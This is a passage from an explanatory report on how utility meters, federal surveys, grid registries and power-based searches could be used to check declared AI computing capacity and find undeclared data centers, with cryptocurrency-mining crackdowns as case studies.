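Smith and colleagues also show how much the result depends on load. In one scenario, they raise the share of time that inference servers are busy to 30 percent and their idle power to 30 percent of maximum. The number of servers stays the same, but total electricity use in 2030 rises by a fifth, to 782 TWh, and the average AI server draws about 28 percent more power. If that scenario were correct, an inspector who used the original assumptions to estimate the number of AI servers from electricity use would overestimate it by about 28 percent.

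Shipment figures don't establish the number of installed chips either. If AI servers last four years instead of five, the country will have about 16 million in 2030 rather than nearly 19 million. The shipment figures are also estimates, partly because companies that design their own chips rarely say how many they install. The study lacks better data, so it assumes that all such chips go to the United States, although Google, for example, also has some of its chips in Taiwan and the Netherlands.

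The study uses measurements for some individual factors, such as idle power, but it compares its national figures with other analysts' estimates rather than with metered data. The estimates broadly agree for 2023, at 150 to 200 TWh, but they differ much more for 2030, for which the IEA projected about 430 TWh using a similar method and different assumptions about shipments. Berkeley Lab's estimates for recent years are slightly lower than in its previous report, mainly because analysts reduced their counts of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024 and the lab changed its assumptions about inference. Neither revision would have affected a total based on data centers' meter readings.

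### The Harvard-led estimate for 403 sites

Guidi and colleagues started from buildings instead of shipments. They obtained a list of 675 US hyperscale data centers, the largest class, from the company Baxtel. They matched the addresses with building outlines and checked them against satellite and aerial images, which left 403 sites with a known floor area. Baxtel had electrical capacity figures for 397 of these. They estimated the other six with a statistical model, and leaving those six out changes the total by about 1 percent.

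The researchers then multiplied each site's capacity by 8,760 hours and by a load factor. This factor is different from the average load in the chip equation, because it is a share of the whole site's electrical capacity, including cooling and spare capacity. They tried four values:

| Load factor | Basis | Electricity, May 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | Ordinary servers, site designed for their rated maximum | 67.7 TWh |
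| 0.58 | Ordinary servers, site designed for their measured maximum | 81.8 TWh |
| 0.663 | Load of the servers alone, applied to the whole site | 93.5 TWh |
| 0.70 | Sites with a lot of AI training | 98.6 TWh |

The study uses 0.58 as its central value, which gives 82 TWh, or about 1.8 percent of US electricity use. According to Edwards (2026), in *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries*, *Nature Sustainability* published the study in November 2026 with the same electricity estimate. The published version puts the sites' carbon dioxide emissions at 25.7 million tonnes, compared with about 45 million in the June preprint, so the two versions must differ in how they convert electricity to emissions.

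Capacity is a poor starting point for estimating electricity use. Berkeley Lab's slide presentation *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* cautions that a data center's stated capacity may not match its peak load or any figure that can be converted to consumption. The Harvard-led team acknowledges that 0.58 is not a measurement. It checked the value by multiplying a server load of 0.59 by each region's PUE and dividing by 1.30 to allow for spare capacity, which gave an average of 0.59. But the 1.30 is also an assumption, and using 1.20 would give 0.64.

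This check also relies on Berkeley Lab's figures for how busy servers are, and a group led by Alex Newkirk, a co-author of the Berkeley Lab study, produced the model behind the central value. Agreement between the two studies would therefore be weaker evidence than it seemed, as with the EIA and EPA emissions totals.

The study can't show how many AI chips the 403 sites contain, because the researchers had no data to separate AI from other computing. If all the electricity had gone to H100s like those in the example, the four load factors would imply between 6.3 and 9.2 million chips. The true number must be lower, since many of the sites run ordinary cloud services.

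Electricity sales provide a rough comparison. According to Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026), the study's estimates for individual states can be set against figures from a utility and from consultants:

| State | Harvard-led study | Other figure |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 15.5% of electricity sold in the state | 28% of sales by Dominion Energy's Virginia subsidiary in 2025 |
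| Oregon | 18.6% of electricity sold in the state | About 23% of the state's electricity use in 2025 |

The study's figures are lower in both states, as expected, because it covers only the hyperscale sites that the researchers could verify. The other figures include smaller data centers and cover a later period, and Dominion doesn't supply all of Virginia. The gaps therefore don't show whether 0.58 is too low. A proper test would compare each site's estimate with its meter readings for the same 12 months. Researchers can't check even the national total against federal figures, because surveys of utilities' sales usually count data centers as commercial or industrial customers without listing them separately.

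## Which electricity and grid-connection records could be used

The meter readings for such a test already exist, because a utility meters every site it supplies. Grid operators, which balance supply and demand across a region, also keep records of the largest users and of companies that have asked for a connection. But these records exist for billing customers and running the grid, and an inspector who wants to test declared compute may have no right to see them. The main ones are:

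| Record | Who files or keeps it | Smallest site covered | How often | Names the site? | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | Utility | Any metered customer | Every 15 to 60 minutes, billed monthly | Yes, by account and address | Utility, customer and anyone with legal authority or the customer's permission |
| US utility sales statistics (Form EIA-861) | Utility | No minimum | Yearly | No | Public |
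| Proposed US data-center survey (Form EIA-872) | Data-center operator | 1 MW of IT design capacity | Yearly | Yes, on the form | EIA; the public sees only totals |
| EU data-center database | Owner or operator | 500 kW of installed IT power | Yearly | Yes, in the database | European Commission and national authorities; the public sees only totals |
| Registry of large loads in PJM, an eastern US grid region | Utility | 50 MW | Standing list | Yes, by customer | Grid operator and utilities |
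| Connection request or contract | Developer or customer | Varies; 75 MW under Texas state rules | Once, then when plans change | Usually, sometimes under a project name | Utility and grid operator; the public usually sees only totals |

A threshold of 50 MW leaves out some large AI sites. With the server power and PUE used earlier, a site just below that threshold could run about 33,000 H100s at full power, or enough B200s to match about 52,000 H100s.

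### Billing meters

A large customer's meter typically records energy use every 15 minutes to an hour. The readings add up to the monthly total, and the highest reading gives the peak demand, for which large customers usually pay a separate charge. If the meter records 17,500 kWh in 15 minutes, the site drew an average of 70 MW during that time. An inspector needs both the total and the peak, because the total reflects how heavily the chips were used and the peak limits how many could have been running at once.

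The US standard for revenue meters has accuracy classes from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, so meter error is negligible here. The buyer and seller have opposing interests in the quantity billed, as with fuel invoices. The exception is when a state declares its computing capacity under an international agreement and also owns the utility.

A bill identifies the account holder, who may not be the company that runs the chips. Many AI developers rent space, and the utility may bill the landlord for the whole building. The inspector then needs readings from the landlord's own meters to divide the total between tenants. A large campus can also have several accounts. If an operator with three equally large accounts submits bills for only two, the inspector will miss a third of its electricity use and could not tell this from the two bills. The inspector should therefore ask the utility for every account at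 the address.

Getting the readings from the utility also prevents the operator from altering them. Many US utilities support Green Button, a standard that lets customers have the utility send their data directly to someone else. An agreement on declared compute could require the operator to give this permission, so the inspector would not need a new law to get the readings.

### Utility sales statistics

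Every US electric utility reports its annual sales to EIA on Form EIA-861, by state and type of customer, and EIA publishes the results for each utility. The customer types are residential, commercial, industrial and transportation, so a data center's electricity is counted in a total that may also include shopping malls or factories.

Congress has acted to change this with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). Edwards's *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026), published before the final vote, cites a sponsor's fact sheet that said utilities would have to report their electricity sales to data centers separately. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) adds that the act requires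 EIA to revise Form 861 to cover computing loads. Utilities can't report the new data on the form until EIA revises it.

The new figures would allow a comparison like the one between sector totals and national energy statistics. Suppose a utility reports selling 2,000 GWh to data centers in a year, and the declarations of all the operators it supplies imply 1,700 GWh. The difference of 300 GWh is an average of 34 MW over the year. One operator may have understated its chips, or the utility may have counted customers that the declarations leave out. The utility could easily have done so, because the act's rules on grid costs cover cryptocurrency mines and software services as well as AI.

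The comparison would be most revealing for small utilities. If a rural cooperative supplies only one data center, its total for data centers is that site's consumption, so EIA might withhold the figure.

### The proposed federal survey

In March 2026, EIA also launched three voluntary pilots to collect data directly from data centers, with online surveys in Texas and Washington state and interviews in northern Virginia and Washington, D.C. (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies in these areas and asked each to report on at least one data center. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) said the topics included annual electricity use, on-site generation, PUE and server metrics, though each site would get only some of the questions. The agency planned a second round in at least three more states by the end of September.

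On November 27, EIA proposed an annual national survey of data centers, Form EIA-872. *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that, according to the *Federal Register* notice, the survey would cover every data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. In the notice, EIA estimates that 1,400 respondents would file each year and that the work would take 12,200 hours in total, or just under nine hours each. 商傳媒 reports that the form would also cover campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, so a single filing could combine AI halls with ordinary cloud servers.

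The notice does not state whether answers would be compulsory. EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter that it planned a mandatory survey once it had evaluated the pilots. A 1974 law, cited in a letter from Warren's office, lets EIA demand data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption." But EIA describes the new survey as part of its statistics on commercial energy use, and its long-running survey of commercial buildings has been voluntary for building owners and compulsory only for their energy suppliers. A compulsory survey is therefore likely but not certain. If answers are voluntary, an operator with undeclared chips can choose not to reply.

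The questions are also unsettled, because the notice describes them only in general terms. Comments close on January 26, 2027, and the form then needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget. EIA intends to run the survey in 2027 and ask about 2026. Even on that schedule, the delay is long, because a site can replace its chips within months.

### Why an inspector could not use the answers

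EIA would collect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. Under this law, an agency that promises confidentiality for statistical purposes can use the answers only for those purposes. The law expressly rules out administrative, regulatory and law-enforcement uses that affect a particular respondent.

Checking one operator's declaration is such a use. Suppose an operator tells an AI regulator that its site used 536 GWh but reports 750 GWh on its Form 872. An EIA employee who noticed the difference could not tell the regulator. Willful disclosure is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

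The law allows EIA to share survey answers if the respondent gives informed consent. A regulator could ask operators for that consent, but an operator that expected an inspector to read its answers would have a reason to make them match its declaration. The survey would then be less reliable for both the inspector and EIA. This is a good reason to keep the survey confidential and get the inspector's figures from the utility.

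EIA chose to keep this survey's responses confidential, but it has no general rule requiring that. It publishes fuel and generation data for individual power stations, which let Quick and others compare those data with readings from chimney monitors. It could in principle collect some data-center figures on the same terms.

The survey's totals could still be used to check declarations as a group. If operators nationwide declared AI chips that would need 300 TWh a year, and the survey found that all data centers used 250 TWh, either the declarations would be too high or the survey would be incomplete. Researchers may also be able to compare individual answers with other data inside a secure system and publish only the overall result. In February, EIA (2026) gave notice of security requirements for data access. Such a study could show that operators generally understate their electricity use,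 but it could not reveal which ones do.

### Registries and standards for large loads

PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., including northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. In July 2026, PJM proposed a registry of large electricity users, some of whom could lose power during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, has since approved a requirement that utilities report customers of 50 MW or more to the registry, according to 商傳媒.

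The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes technical standards for the grid, has sent FERC a set of standards for computing loads of at least 50 MW that take power at more than 100 kilovolts. They become enforceable in the United States only if FERC approves them. At the regional level, FERC has approved a plan by the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, to offer large users "non-firm" transmission service, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. The operator can interrupt this service when the grid is short of capacity.

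In early December 2026, the main US measures stood as follows:

| Measure | Status | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| PJM registry, 50 MW and above | FERC has approved it | Utilities report their large customers |
| Separate reporting of utility sales to computing loads | Now law | EIA revises Form 861 |
| NERC standards, 50 MW and above | NERC has filed them | FERC decides whether to approve them |
| Rules on who pays for grid connections | Required by the new act | FERC must propose them by early March 2027 |
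| Form EIA-872, 1 MW and above | EIA has proposed it | Comments close January 26, 2027 |

Unlike in a survey, the utility supplies the information in a registry, so an operator can't leave its own site off the list. An inspector with access could check whether each listed site appears in a declaration. But a registry for managing shortages needs to record only how much power a site takes, not which chips it contains.

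The prospect of losing power also gives users a reason to stay below 50 MW. A company could split a 90 MW project into two 45 MW sites with separate connections. An inspector should therefore look at neighboring sites with the same owner, even if each is too small for the registry.

### Europe's data-center database

The EU already has a compulsory scheme that covers smaller sites than the proposed US survey would. Its 2023 energy efficiency directive and a 2024 regulation require the owner or operator of a data center with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report every year. Sites used only for defense or civil protection are exempt. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May.

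On the form, the operator gives the site's name, owner, location and type, then its floor area, installed IT power, total energy use and the energy used by IT equipment. The operator also reports water use, reused heat, renewable energy, data traffic and the capacity of the site's servers and storage. The form has no field for the number or model of AI chips.

The energy fields would still be useful to an inspector because they contain the two factors that operators know best. The imaginary site with 50,000 H100s would report something like this:

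| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Installed IT power | 63.75 MW |
| Total energy | 536 GWh |
| IT energy | 447 GWh |

Dividing total energy by IT energy gives a PUE of 1.2. Running the installed equipment at full power all year would take 558 GWh, so the average load was 80 percent. In the earlier example, the inspector had to estimate both the PUE and the average load.

However, all three figures come from the operator, which could misstate them as easily as its declaration. An inspector could check the total energy against utility bills, but not how much of it went to the IT equipment. The inspector could have more confidence in that split if someone independent had read the IT meter.

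In the first round, only about a third of the data centers the European Commission expected to report did so. A national total based on a third of the sites is little use for testing declarations, especially if the missing sites are not typical. The proposed US survey could have the same problem, even if answering is compulsory, until the agency has a reliable list of sites and follows up with those that don't reply.

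The EU directive requires governments to make operators publish their information, except where the law protects business secrets. But the regulation that set up the database keeps each site's entry confidential and limits publication to totals and averages for countries and the EU. A national energy authority can see the entries for its own territory, but an AI inspector in another agency or country would need separate permission.

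### Why a requested connection is not consumption

An interconnection request is an application to connect a new power user or generator to the grid at a stated capacity. News reports sometimes add up these requests to show how much electricity AI will need, but many of the projects will never exist. An imaginary developer that wants to build one 300 MW campus might leave these figures in the records:

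| Figure | Power |
|---|---|
| Requests to three utilities | 900 MW |
| The one campus it intends to build | 300 MW |
| Contract limit this year | 100 MW |
| Highest demand this year | 70 MW |
| Average demand this year | 61.2 MW |

A developer may request a connection from three utilities because it doesn't know which can connect it soonest. It plans to withdraw two of the requests, but until then all three count toward regional totals of requested power. Another developer may have no customer and hope to sell a site with a power connection to an AI company. After a developer signs a contract, it usually builds in phases, and the contract raises the limit on how much power the site can draw as each phase opens. Even the finished part draws less than its limit, because the operator leaves room for hot days and later equipment, and the servers rarely all reach full power at the same time.

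In November 2025, ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, was tracking about 226 GW of requests from large users, up from 63 GW at the end of 2024. Its record peak demand for all customers was then 85.5 GW. In its 2025 long-term forecast, ERCOT assumed, based on sites already connected, that new data centers would draw only about half the power they had requested. It also assumed that projects would start about six months late. Even halving the total would still greatly overstate future demand, since many of the requests will never lead to a connection.

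Howland (2026) reports in *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* that James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, blamed "speculation from developers" for overstated grid-connection queues, especially in ERCOT. Vistra sells electricity in Texas and benefits when investors expect high demand, so Burke had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

A grid-connection request is stronger evidence that a developer intends to build if the developer must pay for the capacity it reserves. In 2025, Ohio's regulator approved a tariff under which large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85 percent of their reserved capacity, even if they don't use it. Requests to AEP Ohio then fell from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW. The charge may also have driven some genuine projects to other states, so the dropped requests were not necessarily all speculative.

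A 2025 Texas law takes a similar approach for users of 75 MW or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose any similar requests that might lead them to change, delay or withdraw the project. The new federal act should also discourage speculation. EconoTimes reports that it requires utilities to get financial guarantees or other funding from the operator before building or upgrading infrastructure for a covered facility.

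Regulators also need to know what happened to each request. In a FERC filing about PJM, the Department of Energy urged continuous tracking of whether a project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled," according to Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*. The department wanted to assign costs to the right customers, but an inspector could use the same record to see which requests had become working sites.

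### What contracted capacity can show

A signed connection contract limits how much power a site can take from the grid, though it doesn't show how much the site used. The utility sizes the transformers, cables and protective equipment for an agreed maximum. A site might exceed that maximum briefly, but it couldn't draw 150 MW for months through equipment built for 100 MW, and the utility's meter would record any excess.

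The imaginary campus's contract limits it to 100 MW this year. At the server power and PUE used earlier, that could run about 65,000 H100s at full power, or about 82,000 at an average load of 80 percent if their peaks did not coincide. It could not run 150,000 H100s for training at that load. The contract can therefore disprove an exaggerated declaration, which matters if a state overstates its capacity to make a later agreed cut easier.

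The contract can also give grounds to suspect that a declaration is too low. Suppose the operator declares only 20,000 H100s, which could draw at most about 31 MW including cooling. If its contract makes it pay for at least 85 MW every month, the inspector should ask why it is paying for almost three times what the declared chips can use. The operator may be waiting for more chips. An old contract with a low minimum charge would be much weaker grounds for suspicion.

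The grid limit has to cover the whole site. A campus with two 100 MW lines has a usable capacity of 200 MW if they normally operate together, but only 100 MW if one is a backup for the other. The line ratings are the same in both cases, so the inspector needs the connection agreement or a wiring diagram to tell which applies. The agreement also leaves out on-site generators, which can supply power beyond the grid limit.

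Operators usually sign electricity contracts well before the chips arrive. If the contract for a campus provides 100 MW this year, 200 MW next year and 300 MW the year after, the inspector knows when the campus's capacity could grow. An operator that declares no expansion but asks the utility to bring the next increase forward has given inconsistent accounts of its plans.

### The dispute over disclosure

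Grid planners want more data because they have to decide years in advance which lines and power stations to build. If they plan for 900 MW and a campus needs only 300 MW, other customers may have to pay for the unused equipment. If they plan for too little, the region may run short of power. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), an advocacy paper, argues that uncertainty forces grid operators to make costly, conservative assumptions. It recommends that Congress require EIA to collect standardized data on each facility's consumption.

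Some senators want much more than an annual total of electricity use. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) lists hourly and peak consumption, the prices data centers pay, their security deposits, and the electricity used by AI servers compared with general cloud computing. The AI figure would be especially useful for checking declared compute because it would exclude general cloud computing, but it would be hard to verify because operators can move work between servers.

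Operators object that such data would help their competitors. A rival that saw a company's hourly electricity use could estimate its computing capacity, how much of it was idle and when a long training run began. Electricity prices and deposits would reveal part of the company's costs and its bargaining position.

Similar objections reached a US court in 2024, after EIA used an emergency procedure to start a compulsory survey of cryptocurrency miners. An industry group and a mining company sued, and a federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey, citing the cost of complying, the threat of prosecution and the disclosure of proprietary information. EIA then dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The case depended largely on the agency's use of the emergency procedure, so it does not show that a compulsory survey is unlawful, but it helps explain why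 EIA began with voluntary pilots for data centers and is now following the slower procedure, with public comments.

Operators also worry that detailed records would help someone attack a data center or the grid. That is a good reason to protect wiring diagrams and the locations of critical equipment, and FERC already has rules to keep these from the public. It is a weaker reason to hide how much electricity a site uses each year, or that the site exists, which Guidi and colleagues could often confirm from commercial data and satellite images.

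Most of these objections are to publication, and an inspector doesn't need the figures to be public. For some checks, the utility could withhold the figures and just say whether, for example, the site with 50,000 declared H100s had ever drawn more than 84 MW for a sustained period. A "yes" would justify asking for the meter data, while a "no" would reveal nothing about the operator's hourly use, its prices or the timing of its training runs.

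## Using electricity records to find undeclared computing

An inspector who visits a known site can compare its declaration with the meter, but finding undeclared computing means searching the electricity records of thousands of customers for use that nobody can explain. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish accounting for the use of known AI data centers from making sure that nobody has hidden ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the first task "power accounting" and the second "power grid analysis."

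Meters may become quite good at detecting AI training at known sites. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which a meter taking at least two readings a second detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. But the inspector has to know where to install the meter. False alarms also matter much more in a search. A rate of 1 percent would rarely cause trouble at 50 known sites, but it would produce about 1,000 false leads among 100,000 electricity customers.

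### How the search works

A data center that trains AI models draws a lot of power day and night, while most offices and shops use much less at night. An inspector can look for this pattern by dividing each customer's average power by its peak. A site that averages 9 MW and peaks at 10 MW has a ratio of 0.9. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) puts the ratio for a typical business at about 0.5.

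For an imaginary utility, the search might go like this:

| Customers still on the list | Number |
|---|---|
| All businesses and factories | 100,000 |
| Those that average at least 1 MW | 400 |
| Those whose average is at least 90% of their peak | 60 |
| Those that are not declared data centers | 48 |
| Those with no known reason to use so much power at night | 10 |

The inspector then investigates the last ten using company records, satellite images and visits. The final cut takes the most judgment, because someone has to decide whether a cold-storage warehouse of a certain size would use 2 MW. Crossing a factory off the list also removes anything else on its meter. The 90 percent rule suits training better than inference, since a site that answers users' questions may be much busier by day than at night.

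Parshall applies the method to US data at a far smaller scale. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips without registering them. With ordinary air conditioning, 16 H100s under heavy load draw about 26 kW, as much as 20 households. Parshall estimates that about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States draw more than 25 kW on average.

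Few of these buildings use power as steadily as a training site, but Parshall's two sources give very different rates. Of 796 metered buildings that average at least 50 kW, six had a ratio above 0.9 in a typical month. In a computer model of the national building stock, only about eight of 492,000 did. At the first rate, inspectors would have about 3,700 buildings to visit nationally instead of eight. The true number could be anywhere in between, because the metered buildings were not a representative sample and the model may leave out unusual buildings. Both sources also exclude factories, many of which run all night. Parshall concludes that computing on its own meter is almost always easy to identify, but the evidence for this is stronger for commercial buildings than for industrial sites.

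Most of the data needed for such a search already exist, but getting legal access to them is harder. About 85 percent of US commercial meters record use every hour or every 15 minutes, which Parshall considers enough for most of the analysis. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of homes with high electricity use to help them find cannabis growers. According to court filings that Parshall cites, the threshold for being listed fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 kWh in 2023, and the practice led to a lawsuit. US law protects businesses less than homes against searches, so an AI inspector who looked only at commercial meters would have a stronger legal position.

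### When random inspections are needed

Chips that share a meter with a larger customer may not stand out in its records at all. For these, Parshall calculates how many sites inspectors would have to visit at random:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share of candidates inspected)^(number of sites with undeclared chips)

Parshall counts about 235,000 US sites that might hold a group of 16 H100s. If 131 of them had undeclared chips, inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one by visiting 5,300 sites over two years. That is about 2,650 visits a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 that the US workplace safety agency makes. If only 13 sites had undeclared chips, inspectors would need about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance. These figures assume that inspectors never overlook the chips. If they missed them on half their visits, they would need twice as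 many visits.

Finding one site is enough to establish a violation, but inspectors would still have to find the other 130. The first site would give them better leads, such as the supplier of the chips or the people who maintained them.

### What proposed agreements expect from power data

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellite surveillance and five include power monitoring. The proposals differ on how to get the power data and how useful the data would be.

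*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring among the methods a country could use without another's permission. The country could obtain grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with devices. Analysts would then estimate a site's computing from its energy use. Wasil and colleagues expect such coarse measurements to reveal only large violations.

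Economists set a precedent for this method when they compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suspected that the growth figures were exaggerated. But China later raised its official coal figure for 2012 by 17 percent, so an analyst who compares a country's declared data centers with its electricity statistics has to consider that the statistics may be wrong.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes an agreement in which states would declare the locations of some or all of their data centers. Other states would use information about the power grid to look for omissions. But a detailed map of a country's grid would also help an enemy choose targets.

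Harack and colleagues suggest that the two states could put their information into a secure computer system that reveals only the answers to agreed questions. One state would supply its grid records, and the other its own estimates from satellites and intelligence. For example, the system might report whether the records explain a 40 MW load that the second state thinks it has found. But the second state could choose questions that reveal more about the grid than the agreement was meant to allow, and the answers could show the first state how much its rival knew. Harack and colleagues think the idea has promise but needs more study.

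Scher and Thiergart trust power data less. They calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which might be noticeable, but that 5,000 draw only about 6 MW, the same as 5,500 American homes. Sites that small could matter because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Chips are also becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so after three years the computing that once took 6 MW would take about 1.5 MW.

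Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centers' power use in 2024. The share has probably risen since, but a search for data centers would still find many with few or no AI chips. They would therefore mainly track chips from the factory, since only a few companies can make them, and use power data as a supplement.

### How detection changes with size

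Koopmanschap and Barten look at three sizes of facility, using the rule of thumb that an H100-equivalent needs about 1 kW:

| Computing capacity | Steady power | Customers with similar loads | Cooling equipment visible from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, large hospitals and universities | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
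| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses | Air-cooled chillers like those on many other buildings |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock work | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

A utility would certainly know about a 10 MW customer, but it could not tell from the size of the load that the customer was running AI chips. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. A list of customers with loads that large would also include factories and cryptocurrency mines, but inspectors could realistically go through it. The same estimate put the number of data centers above 100 kW at 10,000 to 30,000.

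Koopmanschap and Barten write that the United States has millions of ordinary businesses with loads similar to the smallest size. This looks too high, because they cite the same federal building survey as Parshall, whose calculation leaves fewer than a million buildings above even 25 kW, and only some of those draw power steadily through the night. A search at 100 kW would still have far more candidates than one at 10 MW, but the load's shape narrows the list more than Koopmanschap and Barten suggest.

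Satellite images also work best on large sites. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 43 percent of US commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. A program for detecting data centers in satellite images found every one above 10 MW in its test set and missed all four smaller ones.

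Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that power data are most useful as a complement to satellite images. A building that looks ordinary from above may use an extraordinary amount of electricity, and a customer with an unremarkable bill may have unusual cooling equipment. Suppose that satellite images wrongly flag 2 percent of 10,000 ordinary buildings and power data wrongly flag 3 percent, and that each method finds 80 percent of the real data centers:

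| Rule for choosing buildings to visit | False leads | Data centers found |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images flag it | 200 | 80% |
| Power data flag it | 300 | 80% |
| Either flags it | 494 | 96% |
| Both flag it | 6 | 64% |

The last two rows use Koopmanschap and Barten's assumption that the two methods' errors are independent. In practice, a chip factory or a large hospital has both a steady load and a lot of cooling equipment, so the two methods would wrongly flag some of the same buildings. Inspectors could first visit the buildings that both methods flag, then the rest.

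Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge limits to their analysis. The finding that satellites work above 10 MW comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. The paper covers only technical feasibility, but utilities have to cooperate before anyone can see their records, and a government hiding a data center could refuse. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if its operator actively tried to avoid detection.

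### Cryptocurrency mining in the United States

Cryptocurrency mining is the closest real test of these ideas. Miners run specialized computers around the clock to earn digital coins, so a mine's electricity use is much like that of an AI training data center. Several governments have tried to count mines or shut them down.

In February 2024, EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* estimated that cryptocurrency mining used 0.6 to 2.3 percent of US electricity. Because this range was so wide, the agency also tried to count the mining facilities. It found 137, mainly from public information, according to Heatmap. EUCI's *Facing a growing crypto-mining sector, the U.S. to require reports* notes that they were in 21 states and that EIA had exact locations for only 52 of them.

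The often-quoted total of 10,275 MW covers only the 101 of the 137 mines whose maximum power EIA could establish, according to the American Public Power Association. These mines average about 102 MW each, ten times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to work well, so the list is little help in estimating how many small mines EIA missed. If all 101 had run at full power all year, they would have used about 90 TWh, or 2.3 percent of US electricity. They used less, partly because some Texas mines are paid to switch off when the grid is short of power. The interruptions would also make these mines harder to find in a search for perfectly steady loads.

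EIA also tried to get better figures directly from miners, through the emergency survey that led to a lawsuit. The survey went to 82 companies, according to E&E News' *Crypto industry sues EIA over analysis of energy use*. The government agreed to drop the survey on March 1, just over five weeks after EIA asked for approval (Baker McKenzie, 2024). In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still listed better tracking of mines as an option for the federal government.

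The US estimate therefore tests public information rather than electricity records, because EIA did not search utilities' customer data for mines. The public utility in Chelan County, Washington, where hydroelectric power is cheap, did monitor its own customers for sustained jumps in use. By March 2018 it had identified 28 unauthorized mines and shut down 19 of them. Local news reports disagree on whether it then found two or three more a day or about three a week. Most of these miners were paying for their electricity, which makes them a better comparison for an AI company than miners who steal it.

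### Official searches in China and Malaysia

An appendix by Parshall collects evidence from China, Malaysia and several other countries. AI wrote the text, but each case has a source. China began a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining in May 2021. In June, officials in Sichuan province ordered the closure of 26 projects that the state grid company had flagged, but they did not explain how the company had identified them. In September, the national planning agency told local governments to analyze generation data and abnormal electricity use, and to inspect large data centers in person.

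The communications regulator in Jiangsu province also used network traffic to find cryptocurrency mining, and identified 4,502 internet addresses involved in it. Together they used about 260,000 kWh of electricity a day, an average of 11 MW in total or 2.4 kW per address, so a search for large loads would have missed nearly all of them. About a fifth of the addresses belonged to public bodies, universities or companies whose computers hackers had taken over.

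Bitcoin mining in China continued despite the ban. According to University of Cambridge data, China's share of the computing power used for mining was close to zero in August 2021 and 22.3 percent in September. Miners could hardly have rebuilt more than a fifth of the world's capacity in a month, so the August figure was probably much too low. The Cambridge researchers concluded that a lot of mining had continued in secret. A large amount was still running four months after the crackdown began, even though China had state-owned grid companies and a national order to search for it.

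Malaysia's national utility, TNB, found 14,489 premises where cryptocurrency miners were stealing electricity between 2020 and 2025, and put its losses at 5.14 billion ringgit. It looks for sudden increases in demand, checks meters for tampering and has tested extra meters on local transformers. Its smart meters helped it detect 5,133 thefts of all kinds from 2021 to 2025, and the yearly number rose from 379 to 1,900. The increase could come from more theft, more smart meters or both, so it does not show what share of the mines TNB finds.

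An extra meter on a transformer lets the utility calculate what Parshall calls an energy balance:

unbilled electricity = electricity supplied to the area − customers' meter readings − losses in the wires

The Canadian utility BC Hydro compared the electricity supplied to its local lines with the totals on its customers' meters to find theft by cannabis growers, who were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s. By the end of 2015 it had about 9,100 measurement points on those lines, and it credits its smart-meter program with cutting theft by more than 80 percent. Theft was already falling before the utility began these comparisons, so much of the reduction probably came from simpler checks on individual meters and transformers. The method also finds only electricity that nobody is paying for. It would miss a data center that pays its bill, because the data center's use adds the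 same amount to both totals.

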